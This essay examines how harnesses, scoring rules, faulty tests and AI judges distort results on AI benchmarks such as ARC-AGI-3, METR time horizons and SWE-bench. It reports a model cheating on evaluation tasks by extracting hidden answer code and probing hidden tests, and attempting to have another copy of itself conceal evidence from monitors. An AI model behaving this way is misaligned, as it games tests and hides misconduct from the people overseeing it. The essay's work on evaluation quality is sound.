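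OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps explain the gap with results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

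OpenAI recommends evaluations that use these settings because they match how people use its products. It has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but this is a good argument for a developer whose software will preserve the model's reasoning. ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer separate questions. The Standard harness compares companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

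Many reports exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had done this. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. That is still a very large improvement, but the mixed comparison makes the ratio nearly thirteen. A fixed multiplier cannot correct for the harness. The better settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but Astra's 62.7%, on a partly private set, could not have tripled because scores cannot exceed 100%.

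Whether 62.7% looks better or worse than human performance depends on the human baseline. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the environments, which makes 62.7% look well below human level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games, which makes 62.7% look better than average. The human average can be this low because a player can solve a game and still lose credit for using too many actions.

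An elaborate enough harness can make up for much of what a model lacks. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TNW it completed all the levels in a harness that Nvidia made. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported score of 100% on the public demonstration games from Tycho, a system that can build a program to simulate the game and use it to plan. These results are evidence about a model together with its harness, so a buyer can't infer from them what the model will do in her own software.

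### Three ways to score cheating

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes a model's ability on software tasks by its 50% time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long a model can keep running.

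To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The usual curve for this purpose can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

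METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

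| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model completes tasks in the permitted way, and it may underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model gets the desired result by any means. That could interest someone worried about what a model will do to reach a goal, but it is weak evidence of programming skill.

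Discarding the attempts makes the estimated horizon too long if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, because it removes many of Sol's likely failures. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. It also thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring problem comes partly from the harness.

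OpenAI's monitoring caught several incidents of misbehaviour by Sol, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. But the incidents were fairly overt, so catching them is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch misbehaviour that a model hides well. METR partly acknowledges this problem when it says that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

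### Human time as a unit of measurement

Even when models don't cheat, a time horizon is only as reliable as the human completion times used to calculate it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. An estimate of 270 hours therefore depends almost entirely on extrapolating beyond the data.

The unit is also uneven. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's scale shows both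 as a tenfold gain.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines another assumption, that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. Some of METR's estimates rest on a few attempts, and METR used a rule of thumb for tasks where nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which measures how fast horizons grow, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

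This makes sense if the error is similar for all tasks. Suppose three models released four months apart have horizons of one, two and four hours. If every human time should have been 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, but they still double every four months. METR's data can thus be good evidence about the rate of progress even if it is poor evidence about what a particular model can do. ErnestScribbler notes that the trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would understate how long those tasks take, and the error would grow with task length.

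### An audit of the problems models failed

Faulty tasks can also distort a score, and it can be hard to tell by how much, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In each of its 500 problems, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of something to fix. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened its problems before its release in 2024.

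In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4% of the benchmark, or 297 problems, was faulty. OpenAI had chosen the 138 because models often failed them, and a test that rejects correct solutions is an excellent way to make models fail. The audit establishes only a minimum for the whole set:

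82 / 500 = 16.4%

The true share depends on the 362 problems that OpenAI left out. If 5% of them have faulty tests, that adds 18 problems and brings the share for the whole benchmark to 20%. Checking a random sample of 50 of the 362 would have helped. If auditors had found no faulty tests in the sample, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the 362 had them, which would put the share for the whole benchmark at about 21% at most.

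The audit could also have missed the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. Models can pass these tests without solving the problem, so the affected problems would mostly be among those OpenAI did not examine, as would problems whose answers models had memorized. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is another reason to distrust a high score.

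The figure of 59.4% is more useful than 16.4% for comparing strong models, though. Strong models solve most of the other 362 problems, so the differences between their scores come largely from the 138. If one model scores 80% and another 82%, the gap is ten problems, and the faulty tests could easily account for it. The faulty tests therefore matter more to a buyer choosing between two leading models than to someone who wants to know whether either can fix simple bugs.

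People then turned to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but trusted it only until July 2026. Both benchmarks use automatic tests to judge changes to real software, and a test written with one programmer's solution in mind can reject another correct solution. The audit of the older benchmark was a good reason to inspect the newer one before relying on it, but it couldn't establish SWE-bench Pro's error rate because the two benchmarks have different problems and tests.

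### Whether the test measures the ability it names

Correcting every faulty test in SWE-bench would not establish what a high score means. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability, or construct, that people use it to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English may have a perfect answer key and still measure reading as much as mathematics.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), with the help of 29 experts. They found that many benchmarks had vague or disputed definitions of what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety, so nobody can say whether the tasks are a fair sample of that ability. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. When a benchmark doesn't, a reader may mistake a chance difference between two models for a real one.

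ARC Prize is more explicit than most benchmark developers about what its benchmark leaves out. It intended ARC-AGI-3 to test exploring, modelling an environment, setting goals and planning. After Astra's near-perfect score, it said it was not claiming Astra had general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The gap between the two harnesses also raises doubt about what the scores measure. If a model fails because it cannot remember what it worked out ten moves earlier, its score partly measures memory, even if ARC Prize is right that a generally intelligent system should cope with that.

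Construct validity matters most when people use a benchmark to predict performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with success on real research tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam allows that the charts may be correct about the benchmark, but he objects to people reading them as descriptions of real work.

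The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam estimates his benchmark figures from models' scores on a general index of capabilities, using the relation between that index and METR's horizons, rather than measuring them directly. METR's human times also come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam says an expert may be up to ten times faster. If the company's task lengths refer to experts, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3-fold.

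The 80% success rate also affects how bad the results look. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably closer to two hours than to 16 minutes. That figure may matter to someone who can easily check and discard failed work, but someone who needs the work to be right the first time will care more about the 80% horizon.

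An average over all research tasks hides large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A team writing such code would learn little from the average and could be badly misled by the figure for monitoring.

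One likely reason for the gap between benchmarks and work is that people prefer benchmark tasks that a computer can check. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks, by rewarding correct results, so a benchmark may overrepresent the work at which models improve fastest.

METR has begun to test other kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newer evaluations in November. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The same models' success on coding tasks would have been a poor guide to this result.

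### Language models as judges

Open-ended answers are expensive to score because people have to read them. Evaluators therefore often have another language model score them and check that its scores agree with people's on a sample. The scoring model then needs validation too, and the same questions arise about how far that validation generalizes.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of 11 language models with those of people on 20 datasets. The models were reliable judges on some tasks, but agreement varied a great deal with the property they were judging, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. Agreement with people on fluency, for instance, would not justify using the same model to judge whether an argument is sound. Newsroom America reports that in METR's update, models were worse than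 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judges may also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that models gave their own summaries higher scores than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to better recognize their own writing, the preference grew stronger.

Routine validation can easily miss an AI judge's preference for its own answers. Suppose a company tests a judge on answers from three other companies' models and finds that it agrees with people 90% of the time. The company then uses the judge to compare its own model with a rival's, although the judge is a version of the company's model. If the two models are equally good but the judge picks the company's model 60% of the time, the company will report a clear win. The 90% figure was accurate, but only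 for answers from other companies' models. To detect the preference, the company would have to include its own model's answers in the sample that people check.

### Reasons for reusing an evaluation

Evaluators would get little done if every change of model, harness or task required a new validation. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. Measuring how long people take on longer tasks means paying them to work on each one for days or weeks. An evaluation trusted only under the exact conditions of its first validation would be almost useless, as would Buijsman's range of similar inputs if it shrank to a single photograph.

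Results on different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with each increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR relied on evidence of this sort when it used other benchmarks to judge Sol. As with the hiring tests whose validity generalized across workplaces, consistent results in many settings are a reason to expect a similar result in the next.

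A correlation across models is a weaker guide to any single model, especially an unusual one. Astra far outscored Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, but TNW reports that the research company Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its intelligence index. A correlation is also a better guide to how models rank than to how well they perform. The model with the longest METR horizon may well be the best at real research too, and still fail at most research tasks of that length.

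Evaluators can revalidate an evaluation with much less effort by checking only what has changed. A company that moves a model to a new harness can keep the tasks and the scoring rule, run a random sample of the tasks in both harnesses, and see whether the scores differ. If the company starts using the model for a new kind of work, it needs examples of that work, because comparing harnesses won't help.

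Testing a new model also changes an evaluation, even when everything else stays the same. METR already had a rule for scoring cheating when it tested Sol, but Sol cheated so often that the choice of rule determined the result. METR discovered this because it checked how Sol reached its answers as well as how many were right.
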